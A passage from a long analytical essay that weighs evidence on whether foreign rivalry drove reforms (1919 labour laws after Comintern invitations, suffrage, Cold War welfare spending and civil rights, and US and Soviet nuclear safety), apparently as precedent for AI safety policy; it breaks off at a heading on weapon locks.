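Norway might be unusual, so Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared countries around the world. Nobody surveyed elites about revolution in 1919, so they used invitations to the founding meeting of the Comintern as a substitute. Leon Trotsky, one of the Bolshevik leaders, invited foreign revolutionary groups to the meeting in January of that year. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat a country as facing a high threat if any party or union in it received an invitation. *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* lists 28 such countries, including Russia, which they leave out of the main analysis. As a check, they also used attendance at the meeting, where only 15 countries had voting delegates.

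| Outcome | Countries with an invitation, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Legal working week, up to 1925 | About 11 hours shorter |
| Chance of passing a law that cut working hours in 1919 | 41 percentage points higher |
| Redistributive programmes covering industrial workers, up to 1925 | About 1.5 to 2.4 more |
| Length of sickness benefit in 1925 | 16 to 28 weeks longer |
| Length of unemployment benefit in 1925 | 6 to 8 weeks longer |

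The figure of 11 hours refers to the legal working week, not to the hours people actually worked. Rasmussen and Knutsen assigned 72 hours a week to countries with no national law on men's working hours. A country that passed a 48-hour law therefore appears to cut its week by 24 hours, whatever hours its factories had worked before. Multiplying those 24 hours by the 41-percentage-point difference in the chance of reform gives about 10 hours, so most of the effect probably reflects which countries passed a law. Britain counts as a 72-hour country because unions and employers, rather than parliament, usually settled men's hours there.

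The timing fits the theory fairly well. The gap between the two groups of countries grew from three hours in 1916 to six in 1917 and twelve in 1919. When Rasmussen and Knutsen reran the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in various earlier years, the effect disappeared.

They also tested the main alternative explanations. Allowing for the share of the population in the armed forces reduced the estimate only from 10.8 hours to 10.0, and military mobilisation had no clear effect of its own. Neither membership of the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919 with the 48-hour week as a main aim, nor the existence of a social democratic party explained the result.

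Labour organisation is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Rasmussen and Knutsen allowed for the share of workers in unions, the effect of an invitation remained large, but the effect of attending the meeting fell to 3.4 hours and could easily have been chance. Only 25 countries had the necessary data, so this does not show that unions were the real cause, but strong labour movements may have both won shorter hours and attracted Moscow's attention. Rasmussen and Knutsen tried to address this by predicting who received invitations from whether a country's socialists had signed an anti-war manifesto at Zimmerwald, in Switzerland, in 1915. The estimates became larger, but they rely on the assumption that, after allowing for recent radicalism, radicalism in 1915 affected later hours only through the invitations, even though those radicals could also organise strikes.

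The measure is also crude, because an invitation to a small group in the United States counts as much as one to a mass party. The book names Brazil and Turkey among the invited countries, but the list in its appendix includes neither. Outside Europe, the effect is not statistically significant when the comparison allows for fixed differences between countries, which is unsurprising because the list includes only three non-European countries. When the data start only in 1914, the results for old-age, sickness and maternity programmes become too uncertain to rely on.

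A threat did not always produce concessions. The appendix notes a "general lack of reform" in Hungary, where counter-revolutionaries took power after a short-lived communist government in 1919. The United States passed no general law on working hours or social insurance in these years. It restricted immigration by anarchists in 1918 and by Europeans generally in 1921, and its "red scare" brought widespread repression of workers' organisations.

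Some of the concessions were also short-lived. Australian arbitrators granted a 44-hour week in 1920, but it was gone by 1922. From the end of 1923, Germany's government allowed many employers to exceed the eight-hour day. But most of the laws survived, and the average gap between the two groups of countries was still three to five hours in 1989, after the others had largely caught up. Rasmussen and Knutsen think communist parties are part of the reason, because they sustained a radical threat after the initial fear had passed. In the data up to 1988, allowing for these parties reduces the remaining effect of an invitation from 4.6 hours to 2.6, which is no longer statistically significant.

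In this account, the Soviet threat to Norway was that Norwegians themselves might revolt. The Soviet army mattered indirectly. Its defeat by Poland in 1920 and the failure of a communist rising in Bulgaria in 1923 made world revolution look unlikely, and reforms that had not yet passed lost their urgency. The taxes Scheve and Stasavage describe came from a different kind of pressure, a government's need for its own people to fight a foreign army.

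### Who won the vote, and when

In a 2014 study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours. They found that such events made governments more likely to extend the vote. This measure helps separate cause from effect, because a country's own voting laws are unlikely to cause a revolution next door. But revolutions abroad also spread ideas, so some governments may have extended the vote because reformers persuaded them, rather than because they feared revolution.

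Rasmussen and Knutsen found something similar for 1919. The share of adults who could vote rose by 16 to 35 percentage points more in countries with a Comintern invitation than elsewhere, depending on the years and controls used. But they count all adults, and many countries gave women the vote at about this time, so part of this difference may be due to the campaign for women's suffrage rather than to fear of revolutionary workers.

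The dates of women's suffrage only partly support the view of some historians that it was a reward for women's work in the First World War. New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway had all given women the vote by 1913. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden did so during the war or soon after it, although they were neutral. Among the countries that fought, Germany, Austria, Canada and the United States gave women the vote by 1920, but France did not do so until 1944 and Italy until 1945.

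Britain passed its suffrage law in February 1918, a year before the Comintern existed, although Rasmussen and Knutsen's appendix dates it to 1919. Parliament had to revisit voting rights during the war because men serving away from home were losing the vote under the residence rules. The law gave women the vote only if they were over 30 and they or their husbands met a property qualification. This excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vote was a reward for their work.

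President Woodrow Wilson told the US Senate in September 1918 that the country had made women partners in the war and should give them the vote. The next day, the women's suffrage amendment fell two votes short of the majority it needed in the Senate. A newly elected Congress passed it in 1919, when women could already vote in many states.

Canada comes closest to a direct exchange. Before the 1917 election on conscription, the government gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters, who were likely to support it, and took the vote away from many citizens born in enemy countries. Most Canadian women could vote in federal elections from 1918.

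British women under 30 got the vote in 1928, ten years after the war. Women already made up about two-fifths of the electorate, and politicians had to think about how women would vote.

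## Did the Cold War bring larger welfare states and civil rights?

In October 1990, as the Soviet bloc was falling apart, Eric Hobsbawm wrote in *Marxism Today* that social security, rising wages and full employment in the West had all come from fear. He thought that Stalin, whatever he had done at home, "was good for the common people in the West". In his account, Western elites feared their own workers, a Soviet alternative that could spread, and capitalism's instability. Only the fear of a Soviet alternative requires a foreign rival, since anyone who had lived through the 1930s could have felt the other two without one.

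Many people who disagree with Hobsbawm about other things share this view. The London Review of Books' *After the Fall* doubted that Western Europe would have had a welfare state without the Soviet Union. The historian Gary Gerstle thinks fear of communism made the post-war compromise between capital and labour possible, though Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left*, which quotes him, disagrees. Some politicians said much the same as Gerstle at the time. Ludwig Preller told a congress of the West German Social Democrats in 1952 that in the Cold War a generous welfare state "marshals the biggest battalions". But his party wanted one anyway, and anti-communism was a good argument to use on conservatives.

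### A race in welfare spending

Obinger and Schmitt say that nobody had tested the claim statistically before they did so in 2011. They took 16 Western European countries and five communist ones (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union) from 1961 to 1989. They then asked whether a country's social spending rose faster when spending in the other bloc had risen faster. In simplified form, their equation is

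change in own spending = ρ × average change in the rival bloc's spending + other causes.

Spending is measured as a share of national income. The other causes include economic growth, income per head, employment, the number of old people, and how much the country already spent. The important number is ρ (rho). If it is 0.28, an extra one-point rise in the rival bloc's spending, in percentage points, goes with an extra 0.28-point rise at home.

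| Countries and years | Whose spending counts most | Estimate of ρ | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs, same year | All rivals equally | 0.16 | Yes |
| Both blocs, same year | Nearer rivals | 0.11 | No |
| Both blocs, same year | Larger economies | 0.13 | Yes |
| Both blocs, one year later | All rivals equally | 0.28 | Yes |
| Both blocs, one year later | Nearer rivals | 0.26 | Yes |
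| Both blocs, one year later | Larger economies | 0.12 | Yes |
| Both blocs, 1962–69 | All rivals equally | −0.15 | No |
| Both blocs, 1970–79 | All rivals equally | 0.48 | Yes |
| Both blocs, 1980–89 | All rivals equally | 0.22 | No |
| West only, whole period | All rivals equally | 0.06 | No |
| West only, 1962–69 | All rivals equally | −0.31 | No |
| West only, 1970–79 | All rivals equally | 0.76 | Yes |
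| West only, 1980–89 | All rivals equally | 0.10 | No |

People usually cite the result for both blocs together, which supports Hobsbawm. Social spending in 18 rich democracies roughly doubled between 1960 and 1990, from 10.6 to 21.5 per cent of GDP, or about 0.36 points a year. If spending in the East had grown at that pace, an estimate of 0.28 would mean the rivalry accounted for about 0.1 points of each year's growth. That is a substantial effect, but other causes would explain most of the growth.

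The result held when Obinger and Schmitt added five democracies outside Europe, including the United States. It also held when they allowed for countries copying others in their own bloc, although the standard error in their manuscript is so large that it must be a misprint. But the increases faded fairly quickly. By the same estimates, a country lost about 11 per cent of any unusual rise in spending each year, so half was gone after six years. The wartime taxes on high incomes took about fifteen years to fade by half.

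The results for separate periods are harder to explain. The whole effect seems to come from the 1970s, while the estimate for the 1960s is negative but not clearly different from zero. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the blocs competed mainly by military means in the 1960s and turned to other means in the 1970s, when relations improved. If so, welfare competition grew as the danger of war receded, which fits a contest between social systems better than it fits fear of Soviet expansion.

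But something else about the 1970s could have caused the pattern. In the estimates for the West alone, all 16 countries face the same five communist rivals, so they all have the same figure for rival spending in any given year, and the result for the 1970s depends on only ten yearly figures. Anything that raised spending across Western Europe in the same years could look like a response to the East. Obinger and Schmitt's estimate remained stable when they allowed for the two oil crises and for common trends. This makes rivalry a more plausible cause, but ten years is still very little data.

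The more specific predictions mostly failed. Countries near the rival bloc did not respond more strongly. Giving more weight to larger economies made the lagged estimate smaller. A strong communist party at home made no difference. These predictions depended on people comparing the two systems, so their failure makes it less likely that such comparisons explain the correlation.

The data are also weak. Communist governments reported net material product instead of GDP, which left out many services. East Germany and Romania are missing because they had no figures for the 1960s. Obinger and Schmitt filled other gaps by assuming a straight line between known values, including eight years for Spain. The most serious gap is the period before 1961, when the data begin. Western governments had most reason to fear communism in the late 1940s, when much of Europe was in ruins and communists sat in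 several cabinets. Hobsbawm could be right about those years regardless of what happened later.

### Two Germanys and two Koreas

Rivalry should have affected social policy most in countries that the Cold War divided, which is why Obinger and Lee (2013) chose their two cases in *The Cold War and the welfare state in divided Korea and Germany*. They argue that governments competed with the other half of the nation and also tried to set their own system apart from it, which they call demarcation. Demarcation can make welfare less generous, because a government may reject a useful policy if it looks too much like the enemy's.

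In 1953 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, announced a comprehensive welfare reform and argued that his country had to remain attractive to people in the East. His pension law of 1957 raised pensions sharply and tied them to gross wages, which gave pensioners a legal claim to increases as workers' pay grew. East Germany could not afford to match it, and its pensioners depended on the ruling party for increases. The government raised pensions when it chose to, sometimes to mark an anniversary of the state, according to *The Impact of System Competition on Social Policy* (Obinger, 2025).

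Adenauer also faced an election in September 1957, which he won with an absolute majority. Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme*, found that in the 1950s people in both German states constantly compared their pensions with those across the border. The comparisons became less important afterwards, especially in the West. Although politicians talked about the rival state when debating pensions, the rivalry left the design of both systems "remarkably unaffected". West Germany's was meant to preserve people's standard of living in old age, while East Germany's favoured a privileged few and left most pensioners poor. Rivalry could still have influenced how much West Germany paid.

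The rivalry had more effect on East Germany. Communist governments relied on social benefits more than Western ones did, and Obinger adds that their promise of a better life for workers put them under extra pressure. In 1950 East Germany established a right to work in a law whose preamble denounced unemployment in the West. Workers rebelled in 1953 anyway, and from then on the party leaders tried to prevent unrest over living standards. In 1971, after unrest in several communist countries, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged the whole bloc to expand its social policies. The East German government under Erich Honecker then set out to build more than a million flats, and by the 1980s it was spending over a fifth of its budget on keeping basic goods cheap. Harry Tisch, a Politburo member, said that the people wanted social security from their own state and "the department stores" of West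 Germany.

These benefits were expensive, and East Germany and its allies borrowed from the West to pay for consumer goods they could not produce. Obinger thinks the combined cost of welfare, weapons and police contributed to their collapse. Competition for foreign opinion can evidently also produce rights that nobody can enforce. Stalin's constitution of 1936 guaranteed generous social rights at almost no cost, but they were largely not put into practice at home and served mainly to impress foreigners.

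South Korea had as threatening a rival as any country, but did not build a large welfare state in response. *The Threat of Communism during Cold War* (Sant'Anna and Weller, 2019) recounts that the American occupation authorities promoted land reform in the South to answer a similar reform in the North, but also weakened the unions. South Korea introduced a national pension scheme only in 1988 and achieved universal health insurance only in 1989. By then the country had faced the North for four decades, but mass protests had only recently, in 1987, forced the government to allow direct presidential elections.

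### Top incomes and distance from communism

Sant’Anna and Weller tested a different version of Hobsbawm's claim. They asked whether the richest 1 per cent received a smaller share of national income after communists gained ground nearby. They listed 41 events between 1945 and 1989, such as the Cuban revolution and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and gave each country a score for each period:

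score = sum, over all events, of 1,000 ÷ distance in kilometres.

An event 1,000 kilometres from a country's capital adds 1 to that country's score, and one 500 kilometres away adds 2. The study covers 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1990, using five-year averages. It leaves out the United States because American decisions influenced where communism spread.

In one of the main estimates, each extra point on the score is associated with a fall of 0.068 percentage points in the top 1 per cent's share of income. As an example, Sant'Anna and Weller link the Soviet suppression of the 1953 East Berlin rising to a fall of 0.08 points in France and 0.19 in Denmark. These effects are small. The top 1 per cent received about 8 per cent of income on average, and the highest score in the data, 7.8, would imply a fall of only about half a point.

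The score is also a doubtful measure of threat. Besides communist victories, it includes the Soviet interventions in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Obinger thinks these interventions discredited communist parties in the West, which would have given elites there less reason to fear those parties. Social Europe's *Did socialism keep capitalism equal* explains that Sant'Anna's earlier measure combined a country's military spending relative to the Soviet Union's with its distance from Moscow. That seems a better measure of fear of invasion than of fear of revolution.

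The two statistical studies also disagree about the mechanism. Sant’Anna and Weller report stronger effects where unions were strong and communist parties held more seats, and their method assumes proximity matters. Obinger and Schmitt report no additional effect from either proximity or communist votes. The studies measure different outcomes, so both could be correct, but together they don't provide consistent evidence for any one explanation.

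Hobsbawm's argument also suggests that welfare states should have shrunk once the fear had gone. Sant'Anna and Weller found a larger effect when they extended their data to 2005, and took this as support. But their list has no events after 1989, so the larger effect could reflect anything else that changed in those countries after the Cold War. Obinger thinks the Soviet collapse made the welfare state easier to attack, but he notes that later reforms included expansions as well as cuts. He also doubts that a new cold war would resemble the old one, because China has abandoned the planned economy and the main contest is now between democracy and autocracy. If he is right, Western governments have less reason to fear that their workers will prefer the rival's economic system.

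### Did the Cold War hold back the left?

Jacobin argues, contrary to Hobsbawm, that the Cold War made reform harder by dividing the left and keeping communists out of government. The French Communist Party won over 28 per cent of the vote in November 1946, more than enough to shape social policy. In 1947 and 1948, communists left or were forced out of governments in France, Italy, Belgium, Austria, Luxembourg and Finland.

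Welfare grew in most of these countries even though communists were excluded. According to Obinger, the Cold War made Social Democrats more moderate and Christian Democrats more willing to support welfare, so the two could govern together. In Austria, for example, a coalition of the two main parties governed after the communists left the government in 1947, and in 1955 it passed the law that still forms the basis of Austrian social insurance. The division of the left did not prevent large reforms, though a united left might have achieved as much or more.

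Finland fits Jacobin's argument better. About a fifth of voters supported its communists, but they stayed out of government for many years. They returned in 1966 in a coalition with the Social Democrats and the Agrarian Centre Party, and popular histories often credit that government with the breakthrough of the Finnish welfare state. But by then Finland also had some catching up to do with its neighbours.

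In Italy, excluding the communists from government affected who received benefits. The Christian Democrats used pensions to win votes, while communist unions defended the privileges of their own members. Workers with secure jobs did well, but the country had no minimum income for people without them. It isn't clear that communist ministers would have done better, since in the late 1940s their party criticised plans for social security, saying they would weaken the class struggle.

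The argument that the Cold War hurt reform is most convincing for the United States. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a "Second Bill of Rights", including rights to a job, a home and medical care, but Congress never enacted it. Obinger blames this partly on anti-communism, which made social programmes look like a step towards socialism and drove reform-minded officials out of government. Sant'Anna and Weller cite the historian Ellen Schrecker, who argues that anti-communist labour laws weakened American unions and made them less likely to press for higher wages.

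The Cold War was not the only obstacle to national health insurance in the United States. Supporters introduced a bill in 1943, when the Soviet Union was an American ally, and Congress did not pass it. Conservative Republicans and Southern Democrats had been blocking social legislation since the late 1930s. Congress created public health insurance for the elderly and the poor in 1965, while the Cold War continued, after Lyndon Johnson and his party had won a landslide election. Anti-communism gave opponents a powerful argument, just as it gave supporters one in West Germany, and which side gained more depended largely on who already held power.

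### Civil rights and America's reputation abroad

American civil rights are a better case for the benefits of rivalry, although the pressure came from foreign opinion rather than fear of revolution. In 1980 the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that black Americans would make progress towards equality only when whites also stood to gain, an idea that became known as interest convergence. His main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional. Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools for about a century, and Bell thought the Court agreed with them in 1954 partly because the United States was competing with communist countries for support in the developing world. He also mentioned the expectations of black veterans and the harm that segregation did to the Southern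 economy.

The historian Mary Dudziak found much of the evidence for the foreign part of this argument and presented it in a 1988 article and her 2000 book *Cold War Civil Rights*. American embassies regularly told the State Department how foreign newspapers covered racial violence and segregation, and Soviet propaganda made heavy use of the same stories. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the black families in *Brown*. The department asked the Court to consider discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny" and quoted a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment" to the government in its foreign relations. When the Court ruled, Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, quickly broadcast the news in 34 languages.

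The brief is good evidence that officials cared about foreign opinion, or at least expected the judges to care. It is weaker evidence of why the judges ruled as they did. The judges did not mention foreign policy in their opinion, and Acheson wrote his letter at the Justice Department's request, so the letter was partly advocacy.

Foreign opinion had a more direct influence in Little Rock, Arkansas. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of Central High School. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the attorney general that the crisis was ruining American foreign policy. President Eisenhower sent about a thousand soldiers to protect the students and told the country that its enemies were "gloating over this incident". He also had a strong domestic reason to act, because Faubus was defying a federal court. But he had been reluctant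 to use force in the South, and the attention from abroad made delay damaging.

A government worried about its reputation can sometimes satisfy foreigners without changing much at home. In 1955 the Supreme Court allowed Southern schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which in practice let them delay. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 per cent of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Faubus closed Little Rock's high schools for the 1958–59 school year to avoid integrating them, and Eisenhower did not send troops again.

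African diplomats exposed the same problem when they drove between New York and Washington. In 1961 several restaurants on Route 40 in Maryland refused to serve them, and the Kennedy administration, which wanted good relations with the new African states, urged the owners to change their policy. Black reporters from a Baltimore newspaper then put on robes and top hats and pretended to represent an invented African country, and some restaurants that turned away black Americans served them. Maryland passed a law against such discrimination in 1963, but at first it covered only part of the state.

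The Cold War also made it harder for black Americans to ask for more. In 1951 the government prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), as an unregistered foreign agent, but the judge acquitted him. The State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism abroad, and did not return it until 1958. In *Eyes Off the Prize* (2003), the historian Carol Anderson argues that anti-communism pushed the NAACP to abandon broader demands for housing, health care and work, and focus on legal equality. In 1988 the historians Robert Korstad and Nelson Lichtenstein had described how the campaign against communism helped to destroy left-wing unions that had organised thousands of black workers in the 1940s, including tobacco workers in North Carolina. The Cold War therefore seems to have favoured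 legal rights, which the government could advertise abroad, over higher wages and better housing.

Other critics think Bell and Dudziak give too much credit to white elites. The legal scholar Justin Driver objected in 2011 that interest convergence is too vague to test, since one can nearly always find some white interest that a reform served. The theory also leaves little room for what black Americans did themselves. The NAACP was winning cases before the Cold War began, including a 1944 ruling against whites-only primary elections. In 1948 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to encourage black men to refuse the draft, and President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces that July. Truman needed black votes in the November election as well as soldiers for the Cold War.

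The timing of the main civil rights laws fits the protest movement better than the Cold War rivalry. The Soviet Union had been using American racism in its propaganda since before the Second World War, yet Congress rejected or weakened one civil rights bill after another. President Kennedy proposed a strong bill in June 1963, a few weeks after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators. Photographs of the violence went around the world, so the protests also increased the pressure from abroad. In his speech Kennedy mentioned how segregation looked to other countries, but he considered what Americans were saying to each other much more important. The political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith, in *The Unsteady March* (1999), argue that black Americans have made major gains only when a foreign enemy and a strong protest movement both created pressure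 for them.

Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. These laws did far more than *Brown* had because they gave the federal government ways to enforce them. Officials could withhold federal money from segregated schools, and by 1968 about a third of black children in the South attended school with whites. Federal examiners could register voters where local officials would not. In Mississippi the share of eligible black citizens who were registered rose from about 7 per cent before the Voting Rights Act to about 60 per cent in 1967.

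## Did the nuclear and space races make their technologies safer?

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, reactors and rockets, all of which could kill the people who worked on them or lived nearby. These programmes are a closer precedent for AI safety rules than pensions or votes. If rivalry makes governments protect the public from the technology they are competing over, the safety records of these programmes should show it.

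### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

The US government built the Hanford works in Washington state during the Second World War to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and workers then dissolved the fuel to extract the plutonium. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to wait before dissolving the fuel. After 16 days a quarter of the iodine is left, and after 96 days about one part in 4,000.

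The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* attributes most of Hanford's iodine releases to the urgent need for plutonium, which at first led the plant to process fuel after only a few days of cooling. ACHRE, a presidential committee that in the 1990s investigated secret radiation experiments, put the releases from 1944 to 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity. *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, from the US public health agency ATSDR, cites an estimate of 740,000 curies in all. On these figures, more than nine-tenths of the iodine escaped before 1948. The CDC's *HTDS Guide* attributes the releases to rising production and a lack of filters, so poor equipment contributed as well as haste.

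The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over Hanford in 1947 and promptly reviewed its safety. Its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford's operators let fuel cool longer, installed scrubbers to clean the exhaust gas and chose better weather for releases. By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. The Cold War began in these years, so rivalry does not always make a government careless. But the United States was still the only country with the bomb, and it may have felt it had time to be careful.

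The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting their gases, but emissions from the American plant at Hanford had become too low to practise on, because instruments on aircraft could detect them no more than two miles away. On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford's operators therefore released far more iodine than usual in an experiment known as the Green Run. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and did not run the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 per cent of the iodine. About 8,000 curies escaped. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* calls it the largest single release of iodine-131 in Hanford's history.

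The weather kept the gas near the ground, and some readings on plants were 400 times the level experts then thought safe for livestock over the long term. ACHRE judged the effects on public health "quite limited", but this was partly luck, because nobody yet knew that people would absorb most of the iodine by drinking milk. The head of Hanford, Herbert Parker, called the risk negligible but reported that his radiation safety staff would resist a repeat. It is unclear whether the experiment was useful, as ACHRE found no reference to it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work.

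Secrecy limited precautions and kept people from demanding protection from dangers they did not know about. The government kept the Green Run secret until 1986. During the war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had refused to allow a practice evacuation because it would ruin security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, posed as an agricultural official to measure radioactivity in farm animals without alarming their owners. In 1954 officials considered warning people about contaminated fish in the Columbia River but published no figures. They feared bad publicity, and also that the figures would let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford made.

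The Soviet equivalent of Hanford was Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals that started its first reactor in 1948. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up and took even greater risks. From 1949 to 1956 Mayak dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, although about 28,000 people lived downstream and many drank from it. The authorities did not survey the river properly until 1951 and eventually moved about 7,500 people away. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in some 2,000 Mayak workers.

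On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the next two years without telling them why, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. The CIA had reports of it by about 1960 but did not publicise them. Critics suspect that it wanted to avoid awkward questions about American plants. If so, even a propaganda contest did not make each side expose the other's failures.

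The country under more pressure did less for safety in this case, as formal models of racing often predict. But the two countries also differed in other ways. Hanford's neighbours could at least turn to courts, newspapers and members of Congress once the secrets came out.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

Rivalry also shaped the rules for civilian nuclear power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had kept the technology under government control. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that Congress reversed this in 1954 mostly to keep America's lead and prestige, rather than to meet an urgent need for electricity. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and said that countries short of electricity would side with the Soviets if they won it.

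The 1954 Act required the Commission to keep making weapons, encourage private companies to build reactors, and protect the public from those reactors. Walker and Wellock, official historians of the agency that now regulates reactors, consider these jobs incompatible. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Vice President Vance gave a similar warning about AI seventy years later.

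The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside experts said there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The Commission refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the companies answer the safety questions before running the reactor. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped from the plant.

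Private companies were in a stronger position than the reactor's neighbours, because the Commission needed their money. Insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more. The *Price-Anderson Act* of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at $560 million per accident. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of damage, about twelve times the cap. Victims could not sue for more than the cap, though Congress could vote to pay them more. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily to avoid giving industry a "blank check".

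The Act did guarantee victims some money. It also contained reforms that Anderson had drafted after the dispute over the Lake Erie reactor. These made the expert panel a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission disliked these rules but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. So the hurry to build reactors helped to produce a binding safety procedure, but only because Senator Anderson, who was angry with the Commission, attached it to a subsidy.

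The Commission tightened its radiation limits while the race continued. Fallout from weapons tests had alarmed the public, and expert bodies lowered their recommended dose limits. From 1961 the Commission required licensed companies to limit workers' exposure to an average of 5 rem a year and the exposure of members of the public to 0.5 rem. The rem is a unit of radiation's effect on the body.

By the late 1960s, power companies were ordering reactors for commercial reasons, but the Commission was still responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The Commission also took money from safety research on ordinary reactors to develop a new type. Then, in small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break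 before reaching the simulated core. Walker and Wellock point out that the test equipment differed in important ways from a real reactor, but the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. Evidently, an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry can neglect safety even without pressure from a foreign rival.

Congress split the Commission after critics had lost confidence in it and an oil embargo had made energy urgent. President Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster, while opponents of nuclear power wanted one that did not promote it. President Gerald Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act* on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January without the old Commission's duty to promote reactors. Relations with Moscow had improved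 by then, but the domestic causes seem sufficient to explain the split.

### The weapons plants and their victims

The 1974 law changed much less at the weapons plants. They passed to an energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which continued to supervise its own safety. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to obey hazardous waste law. In 1988, two years after the Soviet disaster at Chernobyl, Congress created an independent board to review safety at the weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. In 1989 the Department signed an enforceable agreement with Washington state and the federal environmental agency to clean up Hanford. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Congress let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste law.

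Compensation took just as long. People in Utah, Nevada and Arizona who developed cancer after living downwind of nuclear tests sued the government, and in 1984 a judge ruled for ten of them. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government from being sued over policy decisions. Only Congress could then provide compensation. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* of October 1990, it apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants had to have a listed disease but did not have to prove that radiation had caused it.

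The Cold War was ending in 1990, which made it easier for the government to admit what it had done. But senators had been proposing compensation since 1979, after officials began to release documents about the tests, and the defeat in court had left victims with no other remedy. The Act left out people who lived downwind of Hanford. Some sued Hanford's contractors instead, in cases that lasted until 2015. Congress let the compensation programme lapse in 2024 and revived it in 2025 with larger payments for more people, but still excluded Hanford's neighbours. Russia gave people harmed by Mayak a legal right to benefits in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

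### Fallout and the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best-known safety agreement of the nuclear race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Public alarm had been growing since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In St Louis, scientists collected baby teeth and showed that they contained strontium-90 from the tests.

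Alarm alone did not stop the tests. The three countries paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The two carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. That October they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both leaders then became much more interested in an agreement. The three countries signed the treaty ten months later.

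The treaty was easier to reach because it restricted the rivals little. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, which the U.S. Air Force had learned to do in the 1940s to gather intelligence. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the ban. Washington and Moscow may also have hoped to make it harder for China to get the bomb, but China refused to sign and tested one in 1964.

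The treaty does not meet the definition of a binding commitment, because no court could punish a violation and any party could leave on three months' notice. But the rivalry that caused the danger also helped enforce the treaty, since a country that resumed testing in the air could expect its rival to do the same. The treaty stopped most of the fallout, although France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

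### Weapon locks and exchanges with Moscow

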